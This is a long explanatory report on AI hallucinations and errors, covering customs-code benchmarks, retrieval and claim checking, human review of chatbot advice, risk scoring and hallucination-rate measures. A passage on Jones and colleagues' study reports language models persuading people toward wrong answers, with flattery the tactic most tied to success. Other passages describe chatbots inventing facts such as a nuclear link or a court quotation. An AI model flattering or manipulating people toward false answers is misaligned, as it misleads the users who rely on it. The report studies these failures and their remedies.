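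The researchers also tried giving each model better evidence, in the form of a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. This reduced errors for every model, especially when the report came after the model's first answer, but 44 to 85 percent of the original errors remained. A model can therefore keep reporting a part as visible when both the picture and a written report indicate that it isn't.

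Another experiment suggests that some of these errors arise after the model has processed the picture. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, a simple statistical test of the model's internal activity separated edited pictures from originals with a score of 0.89 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's immediate answers scored 0.82. The model may have had information that it didn't fully use in its answers, much as a language model can store a fact and fail to recall it. But Luo and colleagues point out that the test may have detected traces of the editing rather than the missing part.

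### Customs codes that are wrong and codes that do not exist

People now often use language models to classify goods by customs code. The Harmonized System, which more than 200 customs administrations use, has 5,612 six-digit codes. The first two digits identify a broad chapter, the first four a heading, and all six a subheading. Countries add their own digits, and a full US code has ten. The code sets the duty and can determine whether export controls apply to goods with both civilian and military uses.

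Unlike a classifier with a fixed list, a language model can also produce a code that no tariff contains. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this error from others in a test with 632 products from an online marketplace. It labels a code "Hallucination" if it does not exist, "Outdated" if a change in the tariff had made it incorrect, and "Error but Valid" if it is current but belongs to other goods.

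The best system, which combined GPT-5 with search tools and product pictures, got 46.8 percent of the ten-digit codes right, compared with 95.0 percent for human experts. It did better on the broader levels, getting 82 percent of chapters and 62 percent of six-digit codes right. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Search tools changed the kinds of error as well as the number. When GPT-5 was given no pictures, the tools raised its correct answers from 183 to 270. Of the products it got right only with tools, 55 had received a valid but wrong code without them, 30 an outdated code and 28 a nonexistent code. Most of the remaining errors in systems with tools were valid codes for the wrong goods.

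A computer can check codes against the official list and reject nonexistent ones, which Yang and colleagues call hallucinations. A valid code for the wrong product, which they call an error, will pass that check, so errors are harder to catch in this task.

The conference version of the study uses "hallucination" less consistently. In *HSCodeComp*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) still count nonexistent codes as hallucinations, but they also sort the systems' failures using a general taxonomy of hallucinations. One of those failures is mistaking plastic for rubber, which leads to a valid code. The same mistake could therefore count as "Error but Valid" in one part of the paper and be classed as a hallucination in another.

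Nonexistent codes can be prevented altogether. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls them "taxonomy hallucinations" and describes a program that, at each step, allows only digits that could continue a real code. If the model has written 40, for example, it can continue only to headings that exist in chapter 40.

Blocking invalid digits did not reliably improve accuracy. Before any special training, it raised Gemma-2-9B's six-digit accuracy from 22 to 31 percent but lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's from 11 to 1.5 percent, because LLaMA normally writes several digits as one token and the program allowed only single digits. LLaMA's hallucination rate, as the researchers define it, fell to zero even though it made more errors. After training, the best model reached 71.6 percent, so more than a quarter of its codes were still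 wrong, although all of them existed.

Kim, Park and colleagues also tested a confidence threshold on real cargo descriptions from the port of Busan in South Korea. If the model's confidence in a digit of the code falls below the threshold, the program keeps only the digits before it. One description gave only the brand of some tyres. The model was more than 99 percent confident of the heading for new tyres, but only 33 percent confident of the fifth digit, which depends on the type of vehicle. The shortened answer would be "new tyres", which is less precise but safer.

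| Confidence threshold | Codes shortened | Only wrong digits removed | Correct digits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,362 | 869 | 1,413 |
| 0.6 | 1,017 | 508 | 360 |
| 0.4 | 244 | 130 | 46 |

The remaining shortened codes were already wrong at a broader level. At 0.9 the program discarded more good information than bad, while at 0.4 it left most errors in place. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, 0.6 gave the best balance.

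All these figures depend on the answers that the researchers treat as correct. In the Busan study, those came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so 71.6 percent measures agreement with Gemini. For the tyres, Gemini had inferred the vehicle type from the brand, so the smaller model's answer might have been right even though it was counted as wrong.

Tests based on official decisions have a different weakness, which is that a system may be able to look up the answers. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested models on 200 rulings by US customs. GPT-5 gave the correct ten-digit code for 25 percent of them, and a model that their company had trained on other rulings did so for 40 percent. In January 2026 another company, Harmonize.ai, claimed 193 correct answers out of 200 on the same test, in *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy*. Its system could search 73,962 customs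 rulings. If these included the rulings behind the test questions, the system could have found the answers there. The company mentions controls against inflated results, and its claim depends on how well they worked.

Expert labels can be wrong too. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report that their system matched the published six-digit code for 64.2 percent of the 632 products from HSCodeComp. They reviewed all 226 disagreements, first with a language model and then with a human expert. They judged that the rules better supported their system's code in 96 cases and the published code in 34. They considered another 83 open to reasonable disagreement and blamed faulty product data or labels for the last 13. One published code, for example, described jeans as knitted.

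The review gives good reason to doubt some of the labels, but it favours the system. The system's developers ran it. They did not recheck the 406 products on which the system and the published answer agreed, where both could be wrong, so the correction could only raise the score. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had another expert recheck a tenth of their labels and found only 2 percent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put their corrected accuracy at about 85.8 percent, treating the 96 and the 13 as not the system's fault, but adding those to the 406 gives 515 out of 632, or 81.5 percent.

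## Choosing a remedy that fits the fault

Blocking nonexistent customs codes eliminates that error completely but does almost nothing to prevent valid codes from being assigned to the wrong goods. Most remedies for AI errors are similarly narrow. If an organisation buys a better model when the error came from an outdated record, it will probably get the same false statement again.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
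|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong or out of date | Correct the record, date the evidence behind it and update every copy | Misreadings of a correct record |
| The sources do not support the statement | Retrieval, then a check of each claim against a quoted passage | Claims that match a false source |
| The system lacks the knowledge | Allow "I don't know" as an answer | Falsehoods that the system rates as likely |
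| The system puts a thing in the wrong category | New training examples or a different threshold | Things that fit none of the categories |
| People skip a check or overstate an answer | Review by someone else, who sees the original records | Faults in records that the reviewer also trusts |

### Correcting and dating records

Correcting a record helps only if the correction reaches the people and programs that use the record. In the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database. According to The Decoder, AI is supposed to close such gaps in the targeting system. A program that compares databases might well help, but only if it can read the one that holds the correction.

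Each entry also needs two dates, one for the last review and one for the evidence behind it. Several people reviewed the Minab entry without updating it, so a review date alone could have made the entry look current. The date of the evidence would have been harder to misread. An agency could then bar the use of any target entry whose evidence is older than a set limit until someone has looked at a new image.

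Retrieval, which supplies a language model with documents found for the question, adds another copy of the information that has to be kept current. For *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) turned a Japanese cancer information website into a searchable database in March 2024 and gave chatbots access to it between May and September. Unless they refreshed the database, corrections made to the website in those months would not have reached the chatbots.

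### Supplying the right documents

A retrieval program splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and often adds passages that share keywords with the question. The model receives these passages along with the question and writes its answer from them.

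Nishisako and his co-authors measured how much giving chatbots documents reduces hallucination. They built six chatbots by running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each with the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, with the top Google results, and with no documents. They asked every chatbot the same 62 questions about cancer, half of which the website could answer. They counted as hallucinations any invented names, incorrect information and unsupported claims that could harm a patient.

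The published rates are based on all the questions, including those a chatbot declined, so declining a question lowers its rate. The last column below is based only on the questions each chatbot answered, which matters more to someone who has received an answer.

| Model and documents | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cancer centre website | 22 of 62 | 0 | 0% |
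| GPT-3.5, cancer centre website | 30 of 62 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4, Google results | 30 of 62 | 8 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, Google results | 50 of 62 | 14 | 28% |
| Both models, no documents | 124 of 124 | 48 | 39% |

The choice of documents mattered much more than the choice of model. With Google results, GPT-4 gave fewer false answers than GPT-3.5 mainly because it declined more questions. Both models are very old as of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The advantage of a vetted source over a general search is more likely to have lasted, because even a model that repeats a website accurately will give a bad answer if the website is bad.

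*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes three other medical trials of retrieval, which had mixed results. Retrieval eliminated hallucinations in a trial on the dyes used in medical scans and cut them by more than 40 percent in one on public health. In the third, on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, it lowered the accuracy of two models and barely changed that of another.

*SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, lists several ways retrieval can fail. The passages may be on topic but lack the answer, documents may contradict each other, and the model may overlook a passage in the middle of a long input. The review also cites legal research tools that used retrieval and still hallucinated at rates of up to 33 percent, despite their vendors' claims.

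A model can also misstate a document that contains the answer. RAGTruth is a collection of answers that older language models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked every unsupported passage. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) used 2,700 of these answers, of which 943 (35 percent) contained at least one such passage. In one case the document told readers to scroll to the "Web browser section" of a settings page, and the answer sent them to the "Default browser section". Current models probably do better, but the example shows that a correct document in the log doesn't rule out an error by the model.

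### Checking each claim against a passage

Mulakkayala and his co-authors tried to repair the faulty answers automatically. Their system worked as follows:

1. A detector picked out answers that seemed to contain unsupported content.
2. A program split each of these answers into single factual claims.
3. A language model compared each claim with the source and estimated the probability that the source supported it.
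4. If the probability was below 50 percent, the system deleted the claim, replaced it with text from the source or rewrote it.

One answer claimed that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the statement removed both claims, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept the supported one.

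The third step was the weak point. The researchers could compare 6,921 of the claims with the human markings. The checker had good recall, catching 86 percent of the unsupported claims, but its precision was only 40 percent, with 1,035 correct alarms and 1,549 false ones. The detector had also wrongly flagged 176 answers that contained no unsupported content, and the system edited 147 of them.

Three language models, including the one that had checked the claims, then judged the 916 repaired answers. The table gives the results from one of them, Llama-3.1-70B.

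| Treatment of doubtful claims | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 100% | 91% |
| Deleted | 62% | 65% |
| Replaced with source text where possible | 72% | 69% |
| Rewritten where possible | 79% | 71% |

All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order, so deletion probably removes the most unsupported content. The percentages are less reliable. People found unsupported content in 81 percent of the original answers, while the judges reported it in 91 to 99 percent, which suggests that the judges flag some supported content as unsupported.

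Replacing a claim with source text can also produce an accurate but useless sentence. In one restaurant review, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a complaint about the menu. The new sentence matched the source but no longer told the reader anything about the ambience.

A stricter procedure requires an exact quotation for every claim. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the document, and a person can then judge whether they support the claim. In the hypothetical manifest case, the quotation supplied for "centrifuge tubes" would be "steel tubes". The program would pass it because those words are in the manifest, but a reader would see that they don't support "centrifuge". The program's check alone would have caught Deloitte's invented court quotation.

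The check has to go back to the original documents. *SoK* warns that in a system with several steps, a false claim from an early step can become the context for a later one. If someone had checked the finished ship report only against the chatbot's first answer, the two could have matched and both been false.

### Letting the system decline

When the documents do not contain the answer, the best output is "I don't know". Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers give developers a reason to train models to decline, but users can also ask them to. Nishisako and his co-authors instructed the chatbot with every question to admit when it didn't know and not to make up an answer.

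The instruction seems to have had no effect on the chatbots without documents, which answered all 62 questions. The chatbots that used the cancer centre's website declined all 31 questions that the website did not cover. A plausible explanation is that a model can fairly easily detect that a passage lacks an answer, but has more trouble detecting a gap in its own training. An invitation to decline worked better in the rewording test by Kim, Gal and colleagues, where far fewer errors counted as confabulations when it was used.

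Declining can leave users without answers that were available. GPT-4 with the cancer centre's website gave no false answers, but it declined nine of the 31 questions that the website could answer. GPT-3.5 declined only one of those but gave two hallucinated answers. A patient might prefer GPT-3.5, while an officer about to board a ship should prefer GPT-4.

The people who use the system also need permission to decline to answer. If a report form has a box for "cargo" and no way to enter "unknown", analysts will probably fill it with their best guess. AI may add to that pressure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect appeared even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

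### Retraining a classifier or moving its threshold

When a classifier mistakes water pipe for a weapons component, its developers can use the scores to decide which remedy to try. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5, water pipe usually scores about 0.6 and real components score about 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would remove most of the false alarms and keep most of the true ones. If both usually score 0.9, no threshold can separate them, and the developers need to train the classifier on more labelled pictures of each. If none of the classifier's labels fits the object, neither remedy will help until the developers add a label that does.

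Changing the threshold would have done little for the claim checker in the RAGTruth trial, and a better checker would help more. The researchers tried seven thresholds, from 10 to 90 percent. At the most cautious setting, the checker flagged a claim only if it estimated the probability of support at below 10 percent. Precision rose from 40 to 46 percent, but recall fell from 86 to 79 percent, and more than half of the alarms were still false.

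A retrained model needs to be tested before it goes back into use. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained their detector five times at each of two sizes, changing only the random starting point between runs. At each size, one of the five runs failed. Among the rest, the larger detector scored about four points higher on average, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a real advantage. An agency that retrained a classifier once after an incident and redeployed it without testing could end up with a worse one.

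### What human review can catch

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how well people do this, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the correct answer is five.

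In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. The people with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

That figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Participants without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so many of those who followed bad advice would have made the same mistake anyway. The accuracy scores are a better measure. Participants got 45.8 percent right without a chatbot, 71.0 percent with an accurate one, and 31.5 percent with a faulty one, so access to faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

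The chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Nobody told the participants which answers were false, and their rising confidence suggests that they hadn't noticed. The experiment therefore doesn't support Defense One's report that users in this study relied on AI "even when they know it's wrong".

In another experiment, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0 percent among the other participants. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still accepted most of the faulty advice.

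Shaw and Nave combined the rewards with the feedback, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. With feedback after each discussion, people trusted a model with a perfect record 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the helpful one 38 percent.

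The participants were not allowed to look anything up, so they could only compare the model's reasoning with their own. A reviewer who cannot look things up has much the same problem. The problem is worse in intelligence work, because an analyst may wait months to learn what a ship was carrying, or never find out.

Jones and colleagues also found that conversations with a model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A reviewer who asks the chatbot to defend its claim may therefore become more convinced without seeing any new evidence.

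### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who receives only the finished report can check its spelling, its format and whether its argument is consistent, but a fluent false report passes all of these checks. The reviewer needs evidence not already shaped by the analyst's conclusion. For a report about a ship, that means the manifest, the intercepted messages and the date of each. The reviewer also needs the analyst's question to the chatbot, the chatbot's first answer and a note of every step that involved AI.

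The order of reading also matters. A reviewer could read the manifest first and write down "pumps, use unknown". If the report then described nuclear components, the reviewer would have a specific disagreement to resolve. Someone who reads the report first is more likely to look at "pumps" and see how they might fit its account.

An agency could build feedback into the job by telling reviewers later what the cargo turned out to be, and by slipping in practice reports with known errors to measure how many they catch. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep users of AI sharp or monitoring how AI affects them. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter post about the ship, quotes a source who, speaking to CNN about AI targeting, saw "no real guidance for how having a human in the loop" would prevent deaths. A "human in the loop" must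 approve what a system does, but the phrase doesn't specify what that person gets to see.

### Remedies for the ship case

The public facts about the Chinese ship allow seven explanations, and no single remedy covers them all.

If the intelligence was wrong or out of date before the analyst used the chatbot, a better model would not have prevented the error. Claim checking would not have caught it either, because the false statement would have matched its source. The agency would have needed an independent record of the cargo, such as one from the port where the ship loaded, or a warning about the age or reliability of the intelligence.

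If the chatbot received the record of another ship, the remedy is to match ships by their official seven-digit number, which stays the same when a ship changes its name. A quoted passage would help only if it included that number and the date of the voyage. Allowing the chatbot to decline to answer would probably not have helped, since it had what looked like an answer. That might have helped if part of the right record was missing and the gap was obvious.

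A misread abbreviation or a poor translation calls for a reader who knows the language and can see the original words next to the claim. A better model might also have avoided the mistake. Correcting the record would not have helped, because it was already right.

An unsupported conclusion drawn from accurate sources is harder to catch. Suppose one document shows that a company bought the pumps, another shows that the company once supplied a nuclear laboratory, and the chatbot concludes that the pumps are for a nuclear weapons programme. Both facts would pass a check against their sources. The check would catch the error only if the conclusion also needed a passage to support it. Retrieving more documents could make the problem worse by giving the chatbot more to combine.

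An invented nuclear link is the easiest case. Requiring a quoted passage for every claim would have stopped the report, because there would have been no passage to quote. A chatbot more willing to decline to answer might never have produced the link, but new records would not have helped.

If the analyst assumed in the question that the cargo was suspicious, a colleague could have asked a neutral one, such as "What do these records show about the cargo?" A different answer would have exposed the problem. Checking the claim against the records would also have exposed the error, however the question was worded.

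The last possibility is that the chatbot's answer included "possibly" and the word was dropped later. A reviewer could have found the omission by comparing the first answer with the finished report. If the analyst deleted the word, neither a more accurate chatbot nor retrieval would have helped.

A reviewer with the original records open would have had a good chance of catching the error in every case except the first, where the records were false. Retraining a classifier or moving its threshold probably wouldn't have helped in any of these cases, because the analyst used a chatbot.

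### Whether the label misdirects the remedy

Some people worry that the word "hallucination" leads managers to spend money on the wrong remedy. It suggests a defect inside the model, so managers may wait for a better model, whereas "error" suggests a faulty process and may lead them to improve their checks. This worry is plausible. In the cancer trial, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without documents both gave false answers to roughly 40 percent of the questions, so a hospital that responded to hallucinations only by switching to GPT-4 would have gained very little. Adding the vetted website as a source removed nearly all of the false answers.

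But documented decisions that followed from the label are hard to find. The clearest reaction in the ship case, the letter from the three senators, goes against the argument. As IANS reported, they wrote of false outputs "based on outdated input data or outright hallucination" and asked for an investigation by inspectors general in either case. All their requests concerned procedure, including strong standards of analytic work to keep "AI-generated errors" out of intelligence reports.

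Brittiney V also called the cargo claim a hallucination, but put "Stop AI Targeting" under the headline, a demand to stop using AI for targeting rather than to improve it. In the Minab case, the best-supported fault is an old record, yet The Decoder describes AI as the intended fix. These examples are too few to show that the label has no influence, but the remedies people propose don't follow from it in any simple way. A direct test would give officials the same account of an incident with only the label changed, and ask how they would spend a fixed budget.

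A better model is sometimes the right remedy. Hu and colleagues found wide differences among the models they tested on everyday choices, so some faults depend on which model an organisation uses.

Requiring a source for every claim exposes a hallucination if the chatbot invented the nuclear link, and a human error if the analyst overstated a cautious answer, so nobody has to settle on a label first. American intelligence was already familiar with the idea. Fortune (2024) carried a report on Osiris, a CIA program that writes annotated summaries of public information for thousands of analysts. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, said that its analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty" where information comes from.

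Some evidence suggests that retrieval helps partly for this reason. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* found that it improved the quality of answers mainly through better source attribution. Readers can then at least see where to look. A requirement to cite sources helps least when the source itself is false. The target in Minab had an entry in an official database, so it would have passed a strict rule about sources.

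## Estimating the risk

Few organisations can fix every fault at once, so they need to know which faults carry the most risk. The risk depends on how often a fault occurs, how bad the result would be, and how likely someone is to notice it in time. A chatbot that misspells port names every day may be less dangerous than one that wrongly reports nuclear cargo once a year.

The harm an error causes depends heavily on how people use the output. *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an article from the American law firm Foley & Lardner, gives the example of a promotional demo in which Google's chatbot Bard credited the wrong telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. That mistake would do little harm in a school essay, but shares in Google's parent company fell by 8 to 9 percent right after the demo, a loss of roughly $100 billion in market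 value. Other factors may have contributed to the fall.

The risk also depends on when the fault is discovered. In the ship case, officials discovered it after aircraft had taken off but before anyone boarded. If they had discovered it a day later, they could have corrected the record but not prevented the boarding.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often combine the three estimates using failure mode and effects analysis. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, and carmakers now use the method widely. A team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and works out the effects and likely causes of each failure. It then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the existing checks would probably miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority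 number, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

The table shows invented scores for an office that writes reports about ships.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot links ordinary cargo to a nuclear programme | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The report gives the cargo's weight in the wrong unit | 4 | 9 | 6 | 216 |
| The report misspells the name of a port | 2 | 8 | 3 | 48 |

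Two of the failures tie at 216, although one could start an armed confrontation and the other would probably lead to an awkward correction. Ties are common because the thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers.

The multiplication is also hard to justify, because the scores are ranks, not quantities. Suppose the office gives an occurrence score of 3 to a failure that affects one report in 10,000, and a score of 9 to one that affects one report in 20. The more common failure happens 500 times as often but scores only three times as high. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the product of the scores in their joint handbook with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority and gives the most weight to severity.

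Even with a different table, the scores depend on the team's judgement, and people who have never seen a failure will probably underestimate how often it occurs. The method also scores failures one at a time. In Minab, the old record caused harm partly because the analyst's correction never reached the target database and partly because staff expected a warning from Maven. A team that scored these three failures separately could have given each a moderate number.

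The method forces a team to be specific, which is useful when the fault is a "hallucination", because a row with only that word would be almost impossible to score. If a chatbot invents an export licence, a clerk can expose it in minutes by searching the register, so the detection score might be 2. If it changes "steel tubes" to "centrifuge tubes", only someone who knows the subject and has the manifest is likely to notice, so the score might be 8. Both are hallucinations under the source definition, but they need separate rows.

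### Three rates from the same answers

A team that wants a real figure for occurrence may look up a published hallucination rate, but before using it, the team needs to know what the rate is a percentage of. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 80 right and 18 wrong, and declines 2.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
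| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 18% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 33% | 18% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 90% |

Model B gives far fewer wrong answers, but it has the higher "hallucination rate" if that term refers to the last row. Someone who saw only the 90 percent figure could easily conclude that nine in ten of its answers are false.

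The last row is useful for measuring how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. If an analyst asked both models 100 questions that neither could answer, and they behaved as they did in the test, A would give 75 wrong answers and B would give 90. This difference matters to an office that often asks about things no model could know, such as what is inside a sealed crate, but the other two rows matter more for ordinary factual questions.

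The widely cited current benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the measure in the last row. It comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, and covers factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Its other measures are accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score that adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for refusals.

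In the version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Command A+ at 14 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Its net score was 46, so it answered about 22 percent of all questions incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69 percent.

The next table adds three models from the original version of the test, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a year earlier. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

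| Model and version of the test | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, but the hallucination rate was 26 percent for Haiku and 69 percent for Fable. Haiku failed to answer nearly all the questions correctly, but it declined most of those rather than giving a wrong answer. Fable answered four times the share correctly and gave wrong answers to most of the rest. The comparison slightly favors Haiku, because the 2026 version left out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

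A very low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a program that refused every question would score 0 percent.

Other tests with similar names measure different things. Kalai and colleagues report accurate responses, errors and abstentions as shares of all questions. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries, where a hallucination is content that the original document doesn't support. A model can do well on this leaderboard while knowing very little about the world.

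News reports often mix these measures. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) attributes the 4.2 percent to the Artificial Analysis test, but Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11 percent. The 4.2 percent is close to both Argon's hallucination rate and the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, so it isn't clear which model or measure it describes. Voss also wrote that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22 percent of the questions. On the spring leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, 22 percent was the share of wrong answers among the questions a Grok model had *not* answered correctly. Unless that model answered none correctly, its wrong answers made up less than 22 percent of all the questions.

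### From a test score to an office's own reports

Even a correctly labelled rate may be of little use for estimating the risk in a particular office. AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions to test what a model remembers, while an intelligence analyst gives the model documents and asks what they show. The model's error rate on the analyst's task could be much lower, or it could be higher if the documents are long and contradict each other.

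Error rates from tests usually apply to single answers, but a report contains many claims. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being false and the errors are independent, a report with 40 claims has a $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33 percent, chance of containing at least one false claim. Most false claims will be trivial, so the office also needs to decide which claims could cause harm if false.

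The safest approach is to check a random sample of the office's own reports against the original records, but the sample must be large to detect rare faults. If the true rate of false reports is $p$, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a $p$ of roughly $3/n$. If the office checks 1,000 reports and finds none false, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the office would have to check about 3,000 reports and find none false.

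Counting known failures is a poor way to estimate the risk. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI each year, nobody can tell whether the tools became less reliable, more lawyers used them, or judges got better at spotting fabricated citations. The two counts may also not be comparable. In September 2025, Foley & Lardner described a database with over 200 cases worldwide, over 125 of them American. If Voss's tracker is the same one, the earlier figure of 200 may have included other countries.

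The ship case has the same problem. CNN's sources described one false report in detail, but no one has published how many accurate reports analysts wrote with the same tool.

### Two reviewers and 10,000 reports

An estimate of how many false reports get through also depends on how well the checks work together. Suppose an agency writes 10,000 reports, of which 1 in 1,000 is false, and two reviewers read each report before release. The expected number of false reports released is

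$$N \times p \times m_1 \times m_2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of reports, $p$ is the share that are false, $m_1$ is the share of false reports that the first reviewer misses, and $m_2$ is the share of *those missed reports* that the second reviewer also misses.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 reports an agency reviews are false. The first reviewer catches 90 percent of them, which leaves one. If the second reviewer works independently from the original records and also catches 90 percent of the false reports that remain, one gets through in every 100,000 reports. If the second reviewer sees only a polished summary and catches none, one gets through in every 10,000, the same as if the agency had only the first reviewer.

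Most real pairs of reviewers are probably somewhere in between. To find out where, the agency could plant 100 false reports and record which ones each reviewer misses. If each misses 10 and their mistakes are unrelated, they should have about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, $m_2$ is 0.8, and 0.8 false reports per 10,000 will get through. Multiplying their 10 percent miss rates as if they were independent would then understate the risk eightfold, even though each rate is correct.

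The example also helps compare remedies. If the agency keeps the ineffective second check but buys a model that makes half as many false reports, 0.5 false reports will get through instead of one. Giving the second reviewer the original records instead would cut the number to 0.1.

To estimate the risk, the agency also needs to know how often a released false report leads to harm. Suppose it writes 500 reports a day and one in 20 released false reports sets off a military operation. With the ineffective second check, the agency would release a false report every 20 days on average and cause a mistaken operation about every 400 days. With the independent check, it would cause one about every 11 years. These inputs are invented, but an agency that wrote down its own would at least see which one it knew least about.

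### Why fluent falsehoods are harder to catch

Reviewers tend to look harder at a report with spelling mistakes, gaps or contradictions, since a person who was careless with the wording may have been careless with the facts. Language models make this clue less reliable because they write clean, well-organised prose whether or not the content is true. Foley & Lardner warn that the confident and coherent style of false outputs makes it hard for users to tell fact from fiction.

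Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of the false reports written by people look careless, but only 10 percent of the accurate ones do. A reviewer who has time to read only the careless-looking reports closely will examine 60 percent of the false ones. If a chatbot then rewrites every report so that 2 percent of each kind look careless, the same reviewer will examine 2 percent of the false ones, which is no better than picking the same number of reports at random.

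Reformatting the chatbot's answer in the ship case may have had this effect. Readers can also become overconfident, as people with access to a chatbot did in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

Specific details are another false sign of quality. Voss describes research by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms got citations wrong more often than answers. Reviewers may trust a claim more because it cites a source, but on those platforms they should not have done so without opening the source.

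Other errors can read just as smoothly as hallucinations, such as when a chatbot accurately copies an outdated record. But an error stated flatly is harder to catch than a hedged one, so recording whether the output included a warning, and whether that warning reached the reader, helps in estimating the chance of detection.

### How official schemes sort failures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly avoids the word "hallucination". Its Generative AI Profile, a 2024 guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content, lists "confabulation" as one of twelve risks. NIST uses the term for false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users, and also for output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. This definition is much broader than that of Kim, Gal and colleagues, since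 it can include an error that rewording the question would correct.

NIST noted the objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation", a clinical term, is a doubtful improvement in that respect.

The profile treats excessive reliance on AI as part of a separate risk, which concerns how people and AI systems work together. If the chatbot stated its answer confidently and the analyst trusted it too readily, an investigator could put the ship case under both headings and would not have to choose between blaming the chatbot and blaming the analyst.

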